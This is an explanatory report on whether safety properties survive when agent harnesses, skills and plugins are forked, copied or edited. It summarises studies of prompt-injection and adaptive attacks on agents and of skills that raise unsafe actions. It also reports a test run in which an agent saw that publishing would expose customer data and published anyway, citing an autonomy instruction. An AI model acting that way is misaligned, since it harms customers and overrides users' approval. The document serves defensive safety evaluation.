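# Safety assurance for community-modified agent harnesses, skills and plugins

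## What agent harnesses, skills and plugins are, and how people change them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer, for example by reading and editing files, running programs, searching the web or sending messages. Much of this software is shared publicly, along with written instructions that tell the model how to do particular jobs. People download these parts from strangers, copy them between projects, rewrite them to suit their own work and send changes back to the original makers. Safety assurance means giving evidence that a system does not do particular harmful things. That evidence comes from testing and reviewing a specific version of the system, but each of these ways of sharing and changing parts can produce a version that nobody has tested or reviewed.

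### How an agent acts

A model by itself only produces text. Developers call the software around it the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, defines the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context, which is all the text the model sees at a given moment.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the working cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks why a test fails. The harness builds a prompt from the question and a lot of standing text, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request for a tool call, such as running the test. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the test, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle repeats, potentially hundreds of times for one question, until the model returns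 a message for the user instead of another tool request.

The model proposes tool calls, and the harness carries them out. Text in the prompt can only influence which calls the model proposes, so a firm limit on what the agent can do must be enforced by the harness or the operating system beneath it.

The harness also writes most of the first prompt. Before the user's message, Codex inserts general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the sandbox (a restricted area in which commands run) and rules on when to ask the user for permission. Each item has a role that tells the model how much weight to give it. System items get the most weight, followed by developer, user and assistant items. Codex's command-line version is open source, so anyone can rewrite the prompt text or remove the code that enforces the sandbox. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces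 it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the session may get lost.

### What people add to a harness

The simplest addition is a project instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) describes it as ordinary text in the project's folder, with no required sections. It records information that a model could not easily infer, such as which build command works or which files nobody should edit by hand. A large project may have several instruction files, and where they conflict, the one nearest the relevant code takes precedence. An instruction file gives the model information and influences its behavior but does not execute anything, and Kearns cautions against using it in place of access controls.

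A skill is a folder of material for one kind of task. It contains an instruction file, SKILL.md, and often scripts. The agent loads the project instruction file in every session but loads a skill only when a task requires it. A skill can change how the agent does a task, and its scripts can add new code.

Tool servers give an agent new actions. The best-known standard for them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Under the MCP specification, a server can offer data, prompt templates and functions for the model to call. A server can also change its list of tools during a session, as Bolin notes. The Codex sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits.

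A plugin is an installable package that can contain several kinds of components. Anthropic's *Plugins overview* lists skills, tool servers, subagents (helpers that can take on part of the model's task) and hooks. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as after every edit, so a plugin can act on the computer even when the model never selects anything in it.

The composed agent is the model, harness, skills, plugins and permissions running together. Its deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to use.

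### Inside a skill

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, defines SKILL.md as a short block of metadata followed by instructions in plain Markdown. The only required metadata fields are a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. The skill's folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. Most skills are short, with a median length of 169 lines, or 687 words, across the 138,133 distinct files in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026).

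An agent loads a skill in three stages, which Anthropic's *Agent Skills* illustrates with a skill for handling PDF files. At startup, the harness puts only the skill's name and description into the prompt, which takes about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the user asks for a summary of a PDF, the model matches the request to the description and reads SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. That file points to a separate guide on filling in forms, which the model doesn't read because this task involves no forms. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it, and only its output reaches the model.

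Staged loading saves space, but it also leaves parts of a skill out of the model's context. The model selects a skill from its description before the workflow is loaded, which *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) lists among the weaknesses that malicious skills can exploit. A script can also change completely between versions without any of the new code reaching the model, unless the model opens the file. Even loaded instructions can be lost during a long session. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code restores skills after summarising a conversation, but only the first 5,000 tokens of each and 25,000 tokens in total. Skills that the agent hasn't used recently may be dropped.

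*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with other ways of extending a model and rates skills as only partly verifiable before use. A skill's instructions are prose, and their effect depends on the model and the situation. By contrast, a reviewer can check a tool's schema or the fixed steps of an automated workflow in advance.

### Whose permissions a skill uses

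On a developer's machine, the harness usually runs under the user's login, and so does anything that a skill's instructions or scripts set in motion. Claude Code can run any command that the user could run. Anthropic writes of plugins that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, Kapner (2026) writes that this access includes the terminal, local files and environment variables, where developers often keep the keys to online services. Kapner adds that the plugin marketplace offers no central vetting, code signing or runtime sandboxing.

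A skill's network access depends on where it runs. According to Anthropic, skills used through its API run in a closed container without network access, while skills in Claude Code have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer.

The harness's own permission prompt is a further control between the model's request and the user's full powers. Users of Claude Code choose how often they see it. In Manual mode, the harness asks before file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, which recent versions use by default in the terminal, an Anthropic classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocking those it rates as risky and allowing the rest without asking.

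A skill can cut down these prompts further. Its optional `allowed-tools` field lists tools that the model may use without approval during the turn in which the skill starts. Despite its name, the field doesn't limit the model to those tools, and all others remain available under the usual rules. In the formal model of the survey by Badhe and colleagues, by contrast, a skill may activate only if the current setting already permits every tool it declares, and any tool beyond those permitted counts as privilege escalation. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code "a skill can grant itself broad tool access". The grant applies even in a non-interactive run in a folder that the user has never marked as trusted.

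### A skill that publishes release notes

An invented skill makes these parts concrete. Suppose the maintainer of an open-source library is tired of preparing releases by hand and writes a skill for it. The agent is to draft the release notes (the summary of changes that goes out with a new version), run the library's tests, and ask the user before publishing. The folder holds a test script, a style guide and this SKILL.md:

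```
---
name: release-notes
description: Drafts release notes, runs the tests and publishes
  a release. Use when the user asks to prepare a release.
allowed-tools: Bash(git log *)
---
1. List the commits since the last release. Draft notes that
   follow references/style.md.
2. Run scripts/run_tests.sh. If a test fails, report it and stop.
3. Show the user the draft and the test result, and ask whether
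   to publish.
4. Publish only if the user says yes.
```

Steps 3 and 4 contain the confirmation step, where the agent must get a person's approval before it acts. These steps are written instructions, so they work only to the extent that the model follows them. In Manual mode, the harness will also show its own prompt before it runs the publishing command, because the `allowed-tools` line covers only reading the project's history. In auto mode, the classifier decides whether the command can run. The maintainer could have added a Claude Code setting that stops the model from starting the skill on its own, which Anthropic recommends for tasks such as deploying software. However, the open standard has no such field, and claude.ai rejects an uploaded skill that contains it.

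After some testing, the maintainer may be ready to state a safety property, which is a testable claim that a particular system, under specified conditions, does not do a specified harmful thing, or does it only below a specified rate. In this case, the maintainer might claim that with this model, in Claude Code in Manual mode, the agent publishes without the user's approval in fewer than one run in a thousand.

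### Four ways to change it

Other people find the skill useful. One team forks the library, creating its own separate version of the whole project, including the history. Because the fork keeps the history, the team can still bring in later corrections from upstream, the original project, if it makes the effort. Another developer copies only the `release-notes` folder into an unrelated project. The copy has no maintained link to the source, so the developer has to look for upstream corrections to get them.

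Either of them may then make an adaptation, which is an edit to suit local needs. The developer might swap in a test script for another programming language, or cut the question in step 3 because it slows things down. A third-party contribution is an edit that an outsider proposes to the upstream skill. If the maintainer accepts it, everyone who later installs or updates the skill from that source receives the change.

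Agents can also write and edit skills. Claude Code comes with a skill for checking code changes, and when the agent has to work out how to build a project, it saves the steps that worked as a new skill in the project's folder. It revises the file if a step later turns out to be wrong. Users can also replace a skill without editing it. When two skills have the same name, Claude Code chooses between them by location, so a `release-notes` skill in the user's personal folder runs instead of the project's.

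### How many skills there are

In *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) searched public GitHub repositories for SKILL.md files in July 2026, nine months after Anthropic introduced the format. They found 3,797,117 files in 282,200 repositories belonging to 195,841 accounts. Using cryptographic hashes, they identified 1,877,981 distinct texts, and the other 50.5% of the files were byte-for-byte duplicates. Skills have no package manager like those programmers use for code libraries, and people reuse them by copying folders.

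The hash covers only SKILL.md, so the dataset would count two projects' identical `release-notes` instructions as copies of one text even if their versions of `run_tests.sh` differed. Changing a single character makes a new distinct text, so the 1.88 million include an unknown number of light adaptations as well as original work. The totals are also a lower bound, because GitHub's search leaves out private and inactive projects. It includes a fork only if the fork has more stars (users' bookmarks) than its parent, so the count is a poor measure of forking.

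Counts from registries, the services that list or distribute skills, look different. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that SkillsMP, which indexes public skill files from GitHub, listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June 2026. Only 0.52% of the records that the study's researchers downloaded were identical to another. This is hard to reconcile with a copying rate of one half, unless the registry removes most duplicates before listing skills. If it does, people browsing the registry see the variety of skills but not how widely each one has spread.

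Many skills also keep changing after publication. The dataset behind *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) links 84,200 skills to 750,898 commits (recorded changes), about nine per skill. The dataset covers repositories with some public visibility and recent activity, so skills in neglected projects have probably changed less on average.

This raises two questions about the maintainer's claim for `release-notes`. First, after someone has forked, copied, adapted or contributed to a part, which safety properties still hold for the composed agent, and what evidence could show that they do? Second, if an agent publishes a release that nobody approved, who is responsible for the harm? Those who might be responsible include the maintainer who wrote the skill, the developer who removed step 3, the registry that listed the result, the companies behind the harness and the model, and the deployer who ran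 it.

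## Whether a safe model makes a safe agent

Gringras (2026) notes in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that most published safety tests examine a language model on its own. A grader judges the text the model produces in response to a prompt. Someone who forks a harness or edits a skill usually leaves the model unchanged, but whether the model's test results still apply depends on what the tests established and for which system.

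### The four parts of a safety property

A safety property is testable only if it specifies a system, its conditions, a forbidden outcome and a tolerated rate. The maintainer's claim about `release-notes`, fewer than one unapproved release in a thousand runs, clearly specifies the outcome and the rate.

The claim also specifies the system fairly well, but its conditions are still vague. An agent that waits for approval when the user calmly asks for a release might not wait when the user is in a hurry, or when the project's history contains a sentence that looks like an approval. Evidence that the agent waits in one of these situations is not automatically evidence that it waits in the others.

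The lower the tolerated failure rate, the more testing the claim needs. If runs are independent, an agent that fails once in a thousand runs has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. A tester therefore needs roughly 3,000 clean runs to support the maintainer's figure with 95% confidence. Twenty clean runs are weak evidence, since an agent that fails one run in twenty would produce them more than a third of the time.

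Engineers in older fields are used to stating the conditions under which they assess a system's safety. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Work on the safety of large language models, by contrast, typically looks at what a model might do outside any particular application, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

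### Properties of the model, the harness, the artefact and the agent

Safety properties also belong to different things, which affects how they can be checked. An artefact here means a skill, a plugin or any other file that people share.

| Belongs to | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It refuses to help make a compound more toxic | Send it requests and grade the replies |
| Harness | It asks the user before running a publishing command | Read and test the permission code |
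| Artefact | It contains no code that steals secrets | Inspect the files |
| Composed agent | It doesn't publish a release that the user hasn't approved | Run the whole agent and look at what it published |

The model, the harness and the skill can each have the properties the table lists for them while the agent lacks its own. Suppose a contributor adds a line to `run_tests.sh` that uploads the finished build whenever the tests pass. The script doesn't steal anything, and the model has no reason to refuse to run tests. In Manual mode, the harness asks the user to approve running the test script, because that is the command it receives. If the user agrees and the tests pass, the script releases a build that nobody approved for release.

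*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives a more general reason why a model's refusals can't settle such cases. Its main example is a phishing email, which may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link. The harm is in the linked page, which is not in the model's input, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, publishing a release is harmful if the user did not agree to it, and the model can check for agreement only if the user's answer is in its prompt.

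Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and to attacks on the model's inputs. They also allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), objects to the blanket statement, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. Both positions are compatible with the view that training a model to refuse can be worthwhile even if the refusals don't establish that an agent built on it is safe.

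### The argument from the model to the agent

People might still reason that the agent is safe because the model passed its safety tests and the harness doesn't change its weights, the numbers fixed by training.

A safe model may not make a safe agent, because a model's output depends on its input as well as its weights. A safety test estimates how often the output is harmful for the inputs that the testers chose. A harness keeps the same weights but changes the input, since it writes most of the prompt, and it turns some outputs into actions. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety test for agents, accordingly defines the system it evaluates as the combination of a model, a harness and an environment.

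The argument therefore also needs the premise that the model behaves as safely on everything the harness sends it as it did on the test prompts, including when its output is an action. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested the part about actions on five open-weight models. It presented matched versions of harmful requests in plain chat and with tools available, such as functions for placing trades or changing a student's grade, and used 20 fixed rules to detect forbidden calls. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to a forbidden call once it had tools.

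The lowest figure reflects how rarely that model used tools rather than particular care, since every call it made in response to a harmful request broke a rule. Explicit safety reminders in the system prompt helped but did not close the gap. For the worst model, they lowered the rate from 63% to 39%. Some of the difference between the chat and tool conditions may come from wording, because only the tool prompts named specific tools. The harness was also minimal, with no memory or planning, so the results show how refusals can fail to carry over to tool use, but not how often they do in a full coding agent.

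### Chemistry requests with and without a harness

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested the argument more directly. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, both alone and in each of five harnesses for scientific work. The requests asked how to make a compound more harmful, for instance more toxic or corrosive. Three automated judges, all using GPT-5.5, assessed the responses.

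The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that produced a harmful response. Lee and colleagues use this name even for direct requests, which involve no attack. They measure the effect of a harness as

ΔASR = ASR with the harness − ASR of the model alone,

in percentage points. A positive value means that harmful compliance was higher with the harness. For direct requests, they drew three responses each time and counted a success if any of the three was harmful.

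On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful response to one of the 50 direct requests (2%). The rate rose to 20% in the ChemToolAgent harness, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. The model's weights were the same in every case, so a safe model does not always make a safe agent.

Many other pairings hardly changed. With the harness STELLA, all four models stayed within 2 points (one request out of 50) of their own baselines on direct requests, and so did GPT-6-Luna in all five harnesses. The table gives all the results, with ΔASR for direct requests before the slash and ΔASR under an adaptive attack after it.

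| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone (ASR) | 2% / 56% | 4% / 2% | 10% / 10% | 4% / 2% |
| CACTUS | +2 / −20 | +4 / +58 | +4 / +56 | −2 / +22 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 / +20 | +4 / +58 | 0 / +32 | 0 / +24 |
| Biomni | +22 / +20 | +10 / +54 | −2 / +40 | 0 / +26 |
| STELLA | 0 / +6 | 0 / +52 | −2 / +40 | −2 / +28 |
| DrugAgent | +70 / +2 | +46 / +36 | +18 / +18 | 0 / +6 |

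Harmful compliance with direct requests rose in 10 of the 20 pairings. Under the adaptive attack, it rose in 19, often by much more. The exception was CACTUS with GPT-5.2, where the rate was 20 percentage points lower than the model's own. GPT-6-Luna in STELLA would have passed a test made up of direct requests, but the adaptive attack succeeded on 30% of requests, compared with 2% for the model alone. Lee and colleagues ran the attack only once for each pairing because of its cost, so the size of these effects is less certain than their direction.

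ΔASR can also be zero when a model's behavior has changed. GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46% of direct requests by itself, but only about 9% in DrugAgent. Harmful responses did not increase, probably because many answers were incomplete or technically wrong. Lee and colleagues warn against relying on such errors for safety, since better models will make fewer of them.

The results also depend on how harmful responses are counted. With GPT-5.2, DrugAgent gave at least one harmful response in three to 72% of requests, while 50% of its individual responses were harmful on average. When Lee and colleagues reworded the requests into the past tense, STELLA with GPT-5.6-Luna was 4 points worse than the model alone on the three-response measure but 4 points better on the average. A limit on the rate of harmful responses is therefore meaningful only if it specifies how to count them.

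### A larger study with smaller effects

Gringras ran a much larger experiment, with 60,112 scored evaluations of six models, and found little average effect for two of three harness types. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three harnesses:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls.
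- A multi-agent harness, in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first may revise it.
- Map-reduce, which splits a question into smaller ones, has separate calls answer them and combines the results.

Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time without a harness, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent harness. Both differences fall within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for practical equivalence. With map-reduce, the rate fell 7.3 points to 68.6%, or one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

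Individual models often differed widely from these averages. On the sycophancy test with map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted the user's pressure changed by an average of 0.4 points across the five models, but it fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. Even ReAct and the multi-agent harness met the 2-point standard in only four of their eight comparisons on individual tests. The result for those two harnesses is therefore reassuring about the average but is weaker evidence about any particular agent.

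It is also unclear how much of the 7.3-point drop reflects less safe behavior. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it passed smaller questions to the separate calls. Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items and found that safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 points, though the two formats were also scored differently, so the gap can't be attributed to format alone. When Gringras put the options back into map-reduce on a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none.

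Anyone who runs these tests through this harness will get the lower scores, but much of the drop seems to come from how the harness changed the questions. A harness could also raise a safety score by changing the form of a question without making the agent any safer.

### What the two studies support together

Lee and colleagues measured help with harmful requests in harnesses that researchers had built for scientific work. Gringras measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals in simple harnesses written for the experiment. The ReAct version had only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad as tools. Small average effects in one setting don't contradict large effects for particular pairings in the other.

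In both studies, the same harness improved one model's results and worsened another's. This is evidence against inferring an agent's safety from its model's safety, and equally against assuming that harnesses make models less safe. It is reasonable to conclude that each combination of model and harness needs its own test, as both papers recommend. Lee and colleagues also recommend repeating the test whenever the model, instructions, tools or control logic change.

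Tests of agents that work with files and programs support the same conclusion. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks in which some of the material, such as a message or a configuration guide, contained an adversarial instruction. With the model GLM-5.2, the attacks succeeded in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% in Nanobot. The harness also changed which of the tested models was safest, from GLM-5.2 in Nanobot to MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw.

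An agent can seem safe merely because it is too weak to finish the task. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless version and scoring safety only where the agent completed the harmless version in all four attempts. GLM-5.3 completed 96.2% of the harmless tasks in each of two harnesses, Codex and the very small Mini-SWE-agent. However, it caused harm at least once in four attempts on 77.0% of the scored tasks in Codex, compared with 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent.

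One Codex run suggests how the text of a harness can have this effect. The task required the model Kimi-K3 to let people download a company's internal support files without logging in, and then to publish the release. The model noted in its reasoning that this would expose customers' data, and considered pausing. It then published, citing the harness's setting against asking for approval and its instruction to work autonomously. In another run with the same harness, the model decided that the instruction didn't justify bypassing safety, and stopped. Feng and colleagues had switched off permission checks in Codex and Claude Code, so their results describe agents without one of the main safety properties those harnesses can provide.

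Testing the model on its own is still useful. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the weakest model caused harm on at least 89% of scored tasks in every harness. *ActBench* (2026), a test of agents that assist with office work, found that changing the model affected attack success more than changing the harness did, and that no harness made the model used for the comparison safe. Poor results for a model are therefore a strong warning about any agent built on it. Good results are a reason to choose the model, but the agent still needs to be tested.

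### From a whole harness to a single edit

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Gringras isolated the effect of a community edit. They mainly compared a bare model with a complete harness, which adds instructions, tools, memory and repeated calls at once. Someone who adapts a skill starts with a working agent and may change a single sentence. Lee and colleagues also disabled individual components of STELLA. With GPT-5.5 under the adaptive attack, its rate was 54% with all components, 52% without external tools and 56% without memory. These differences are too small to show which part of the harness caused the rise from 2%, and the parts are too interdependent to separate cleanly.

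In a follow-up experiment that more closely resembled an edit to a harness, Gringras kept the number of model calls fixed and varied only the wording of the review instructions. Mild wording changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points. Wording that pressed the model hard to look for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22 points (Mistral Large 2). Models more often answered that a question could not be settled, even when the passage contained the answer. A contributor could easily propose such wording as a safety improvement. Gringras wrote these variants for the experiment, and the comparison is descriptive, without the planned statistical tests.

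The closest test of skills is *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). They kept the model, system prompt, tools and permissions the same and changed only whether the agent received the text of some skills. The skills described legitimate procedures and contained no harmful instructions. Across five mostly small models and three sets of tasks, the skills raised success on harmless requests by 10.3 points on average, and raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action by the same amount. In one simulated household task, an agent without skills refused to microwave a phone, while the agent with skills recognised the danger but microwaved it anyway.

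Agents acted unsafely on 53.4% of harmful requests with skills matched to the task, compared with 39.1% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the skills with unrelated text of the same length. Prompt length therefore does not explain the higher rate. Clear procedures seem to help an agent carry out a task whether or not it is harmful. After 100 rounds of edits to the skills, chosen only for better performance on harmless tasks, the rate of unsafe actions had risen by a further 4.9 percentage points. People who adapt skills to make them more useful may also be making agents less safe without knowing it.

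A control outside the model offset much of the effect. When Zhang and colleagues added a guard that checked each tool call before it ran, unsafe actions fell by 24 to 46 points, depending on the set of tasks, and the agents kept some of their gains on harmless work. So a harness can make up for a skill change that weakens an agent, but the agent can lose that protection if someone forks the harness and removes the guard.

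An automated editor made the revisions in this experiment, and the unsafe actions followed harmful requests. The user of `release-notes` makes a legitimate request, and the danger is that the agent goes ahead too soon. To measure the effect of a developer deleting the question in step 3, a tester would need to run the original and edited skills with the same model, harness, permissions and requests, and count the unapproved releases from each.

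## Whether safety survives copying and editing

Deleting the question in step 3 is a deliberate edit, and a tester can compare the versions before and after it. But a copied skill can be unsafe even when nobody has edited it. The maintainer's claim about `release-notes` covers one version in one setting. It may not hold for someone whose copy is out of date, has different text, or runs in a different setting.

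### Three ways to lose a safety property

A missed fix is an upstream correction that never reaches a copy or fork. Suppose the maintainer fixes `run_tests.sh`, which reported success when it found no tests to run. A developer who copied the folder before the fix still has the old script, so the agent may tell the user that the tests passed when none ran. Copying didn't introduce the flaw, but anyone who trusts the copy because of the maintainer's current claim is relying on a claim about the corrected script.

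An edit removes a safeguard if it deletes or weakens whatever prevented the harm, as when the developer cuts the question in step 3. The developer knows about the change, but people who later copy the edited version may not.

A safeguard can stop working when its surroundings change, even if its wording stays the same. For example, a developer might copy `release-notes` into a project that publishes automatically whenever its main branch changes. The agent saves the draft notes to that branch so that the user can read them, and this triggers the release before the agent asks its question.

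Comparing files is the cheapest way to look for such losses, but it doesn't reveal all of them:

| | Copy against the version it came from | Copy against current upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fix | Same | Different |
| Removed safeguard | Different | Different |
| Changed surroundings | Same | Same |

### Fixes that never reach the copies

Copied skills rarely keep up with their sources. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) matched skills on the registry skills.sh with skills in ordinary GitHub projects, first by name and then by text similarity. It found 2,462 copies related to software work. Three quarters were almost word for word the same as the source when projects added them, and 53% were not changed locally afterwards.

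Of the 1,295 copies that nobody changed, 40.2% had a source that later changed. In another 689 cases, both the copy and the source had changed, and 62.3% of those copies had diverged from the source instead of taking in its update. By these figures, only about 260 of the roughly 1,210 copies with a changed source, or 21%, took in the update.

*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) reports almost the same figure from much more data. Of the copies whose source later changed, 20.9% followed the change. The study used the Git history of the SKILL.md files in the GitSkills dataset to reconstruct when each project acquired each skill, and it covers 2,193,119 of these adoptions.

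Seddik also grouped the projects that held exactly the same version of a skill in a given week, and checked whether they all moved to the same next version. They did so in only 11.1% of changes. The odds of this were 3.3 times higher when one owner held all the copies, and it almost never happened across several owners. The maintainer of `release-notes` might therefore be able to update the skill in all their own projects, but can't expect other people to update their copies to match.

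The 11.1% figure depends only on which project held which version at what time. The 20.9% figure also depends on identifying the source of each copy, which is harder. Seddik checked the reconstruction against 1,534 folders in which an installation program had recorded the source. The reconstructed dates were within a week of the recorded ones in 94.6% of cases, but the reconstructed source matched the recorded one in only 26.7%. The method tends to name large catalogues that already held the skill, so it is better at identifying who distributes a skill than who wrote it. Gao and colleagues matched copies in a different way and got a similar result, which makes the follow rate more credible.

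Neither study separates safety fixes from other changes, and missing some changes, such as a reworded example, doesn't make a copy less safe. But the figures show that changes of any kind rarely reach copies, and a safety fix would have to reach them the same way.

### The comparison with copied code

Seddik contrasts the 20.9% with copied code files, which reportedly adopt upstream security fixes in 47% to 84% of cases. The range comes from *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* by He, Mockus and colleagues (2026), who found 17,314 commits in which developers had copied a file containing a now publicly catalogued vulnerability. The exact corrected file later appeared in the project in 47% of these cases, while in 84% somebody later changed the vulnerable file in some way.

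The lower figure omits handwritten fixes, and the higher one includes edits that may have been unrelated to the vulnerability. He et al. therefore treat the two figures as bounds on what they could observe and warn against reading them as a patch rate.

The time periods also differ. He and colleagues found a median delay of 640 days between the upstream fix and the later change in the copy, among cases where they could date both. Seddik's data cover only the first ten months of the skill format. Many code copies that eventually received a correction would have counted as not following if measured after ten months. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that people who copy skills are more careless than people who copy code, though the measured follow rate for skills is still low.

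Research on code also suggests why fixes don't reach copies. In a sample of 690,500 copying events of all kinds, He and colleagues found a usable record of the file's origin in 4.3% and a record of its version in 2.0%. Without these records, developers and automated tools can't tell that there is a fix to fetch. PointCloudLibrary contained code copied from the compression library zlib and went nearly nine years without a fix for a 2016 vulnerability.

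### Forks that fall behind

Forks should do better than copies, since their owners can pull in upstream changes. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works in 3,820 forks of 977 popular software projects. The forks all had recent activity, at least ten stars and at least 100 commits of their own, so the sample excludes neglected forks, which probably miss the most upstream changes.

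One study traced 33,767 commits from their creation, through acceptance upstream, to the last fork that took them in. Half reached that fork within 3.2 days, but a tenth took more than 50. Waiting for forks to pull the change accounted for 72.9% of the time. Frequent pulling did not prevent delay, since 414 forks had pulled more than 1,000 times and still ran more than ten days behind on average. These times exclude changes that never reached a fork.

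The researchers used an automated filter to find useful commits that one fork had made and another project in the same family seemed to lack, then examined 153 security-related cases by hand. In 83, the other project had not applied the fix and was potentially open to a known vulnerability. The researchers built working demonstrations for 35 of these. Because the filter selected likely cases, 83 in 153 is not the rate for forks in general, but the cases do show that security fixes can fail to spread even among projects with active forks.

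A fork that people depend on may also stop being maintained without any announcement. In 2025, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in a family of Rust libraries that read archive files. The most widely used fork, tokio-tar, was effectively abandoned and would not get a patch. Its users, some of whom had probably chosen it while it was still maintained, had to switch to astral-tokio-tar, a fork that had been patched.

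The team that forked the library with `release-notes` can use Git to see which upstream commits its fork lacks. But if the team has edited the same lines of `run_tests.sh` that an upstream commit changed, someone has to combine the two versions by hand.

### Finding the copies

To warn people about the flaw in `run_tests.sh`, the maintainer would first have to find their copies. A search by cryptographic hash finds only identical files. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, built a clone detector, SkillReuse, to find edited copies too. It compares the metadata, prose and code of two SKILL.md files separately and estimates

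P(clone) = σ(w · x + b),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples. The eight values in x are the similarity of the whole text, the similarity of each of the three parts, the products of those three taken in pairs, and the similarity of the files' structure. Because of the products, a match in both metadata and prose can count for more than the two matches would separately.

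On a benchmark of 300 pairs of skills, SkillReuse detected every clone that was identical, relabelled or partly edited, and 81% of those with the same purpose but heavily changed text. Among 137,470 skills from the registry SkillsMP, it found that 66.8% had at least one clone, but only 14.6% were exact duplicates. In 95.3% of the clone pairs, the two skills belonged to different authors. Half the benchmark pairs were clones and half were unrelated, but nearly all of the 9.4 billion possible pairs in the registry are unrelated, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce many false links.

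A clone of a flawed skill may not have the same flaw. Zhu and colleagues started from 938 skills containing code patterns associated with security weaknesses, such as passwords written into the file, and followed the links to 6,376 related skills. Only 16% of the links led to a skill with the same pattern. Some skills may resemble each other because their authors independently described the same procedure, and a skill that looks like a clone of a malicious one may be the harmless original that the malicious skill's author copied.

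Such a search would give the maintainer of `release-notes` a list of projects to check. It would not show which of them have the faulty script, because SkillReuse reads only SKILL.md and the fault is in `run_tests.sh`.

### Reviewing skills before they spread

If corrections seldom reach existing copies, reviewing a skill before people copy it may be more effective. Seddik found that projects copy whole catalogues of skills far more often than they adopt single ones, and that a few repositories are the source of almost all copies. Reviewers could therefore concentrate on those repositories, if they can identify them early.

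Seddik modelled how copiers choose among the repositories that already hold a set of skills, based on each repository's number of skills, past copies, stars and age. For copies of 10 to 99 skills at once, the coefficient on the logarithm of past copies was 1.64, so a repository with twice as many past copies is about three times (2^1.64) as likely to be the next source, other things being equal.

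The model ranked repositories using data from before 1 April 2026. Seddik then calculated that reviewing the 100 highest-ranked repositories and removing every high-risk skill from them would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills. Doing the same for the 100 repositories with the most stars would have prevented 0.5%. The model's ranking also did better than stars when Seddik moved the cutoff a month earlier or later.

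Even with a ranking chosen in hindsight, such reviews would have prevented only about a quarter of the high-risk adoptions, because roughly half involved new skills. Seddik counts a skill as high-risk if it includes executable files, approves tools in advance or instructs the agent to take risky actions, so the label describes what a skill can do and doesn't imply malice. `release-notes` meets the first two criteria, and a sensible reviewer might well keep it.

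The calculation also assumes that people who can't get a skill from a reviewed repository won't get it from another one, and it relies on the same reconstructed links, which matched the recorded source in only 26.7% of the checked cases. Seddik replies that the evaluation requires knowing only which repositories distribute skills, not who wrote them. This defends the ranking better than it defends the exact percentage, because removing a skill from a catalogue doesn't affect people who got it elsewhere. The ranking's large advantage over ranking by stars is strong evidence that popularity is a poor guide to where reviews would do the most good.

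### What people change when they adapt a skill

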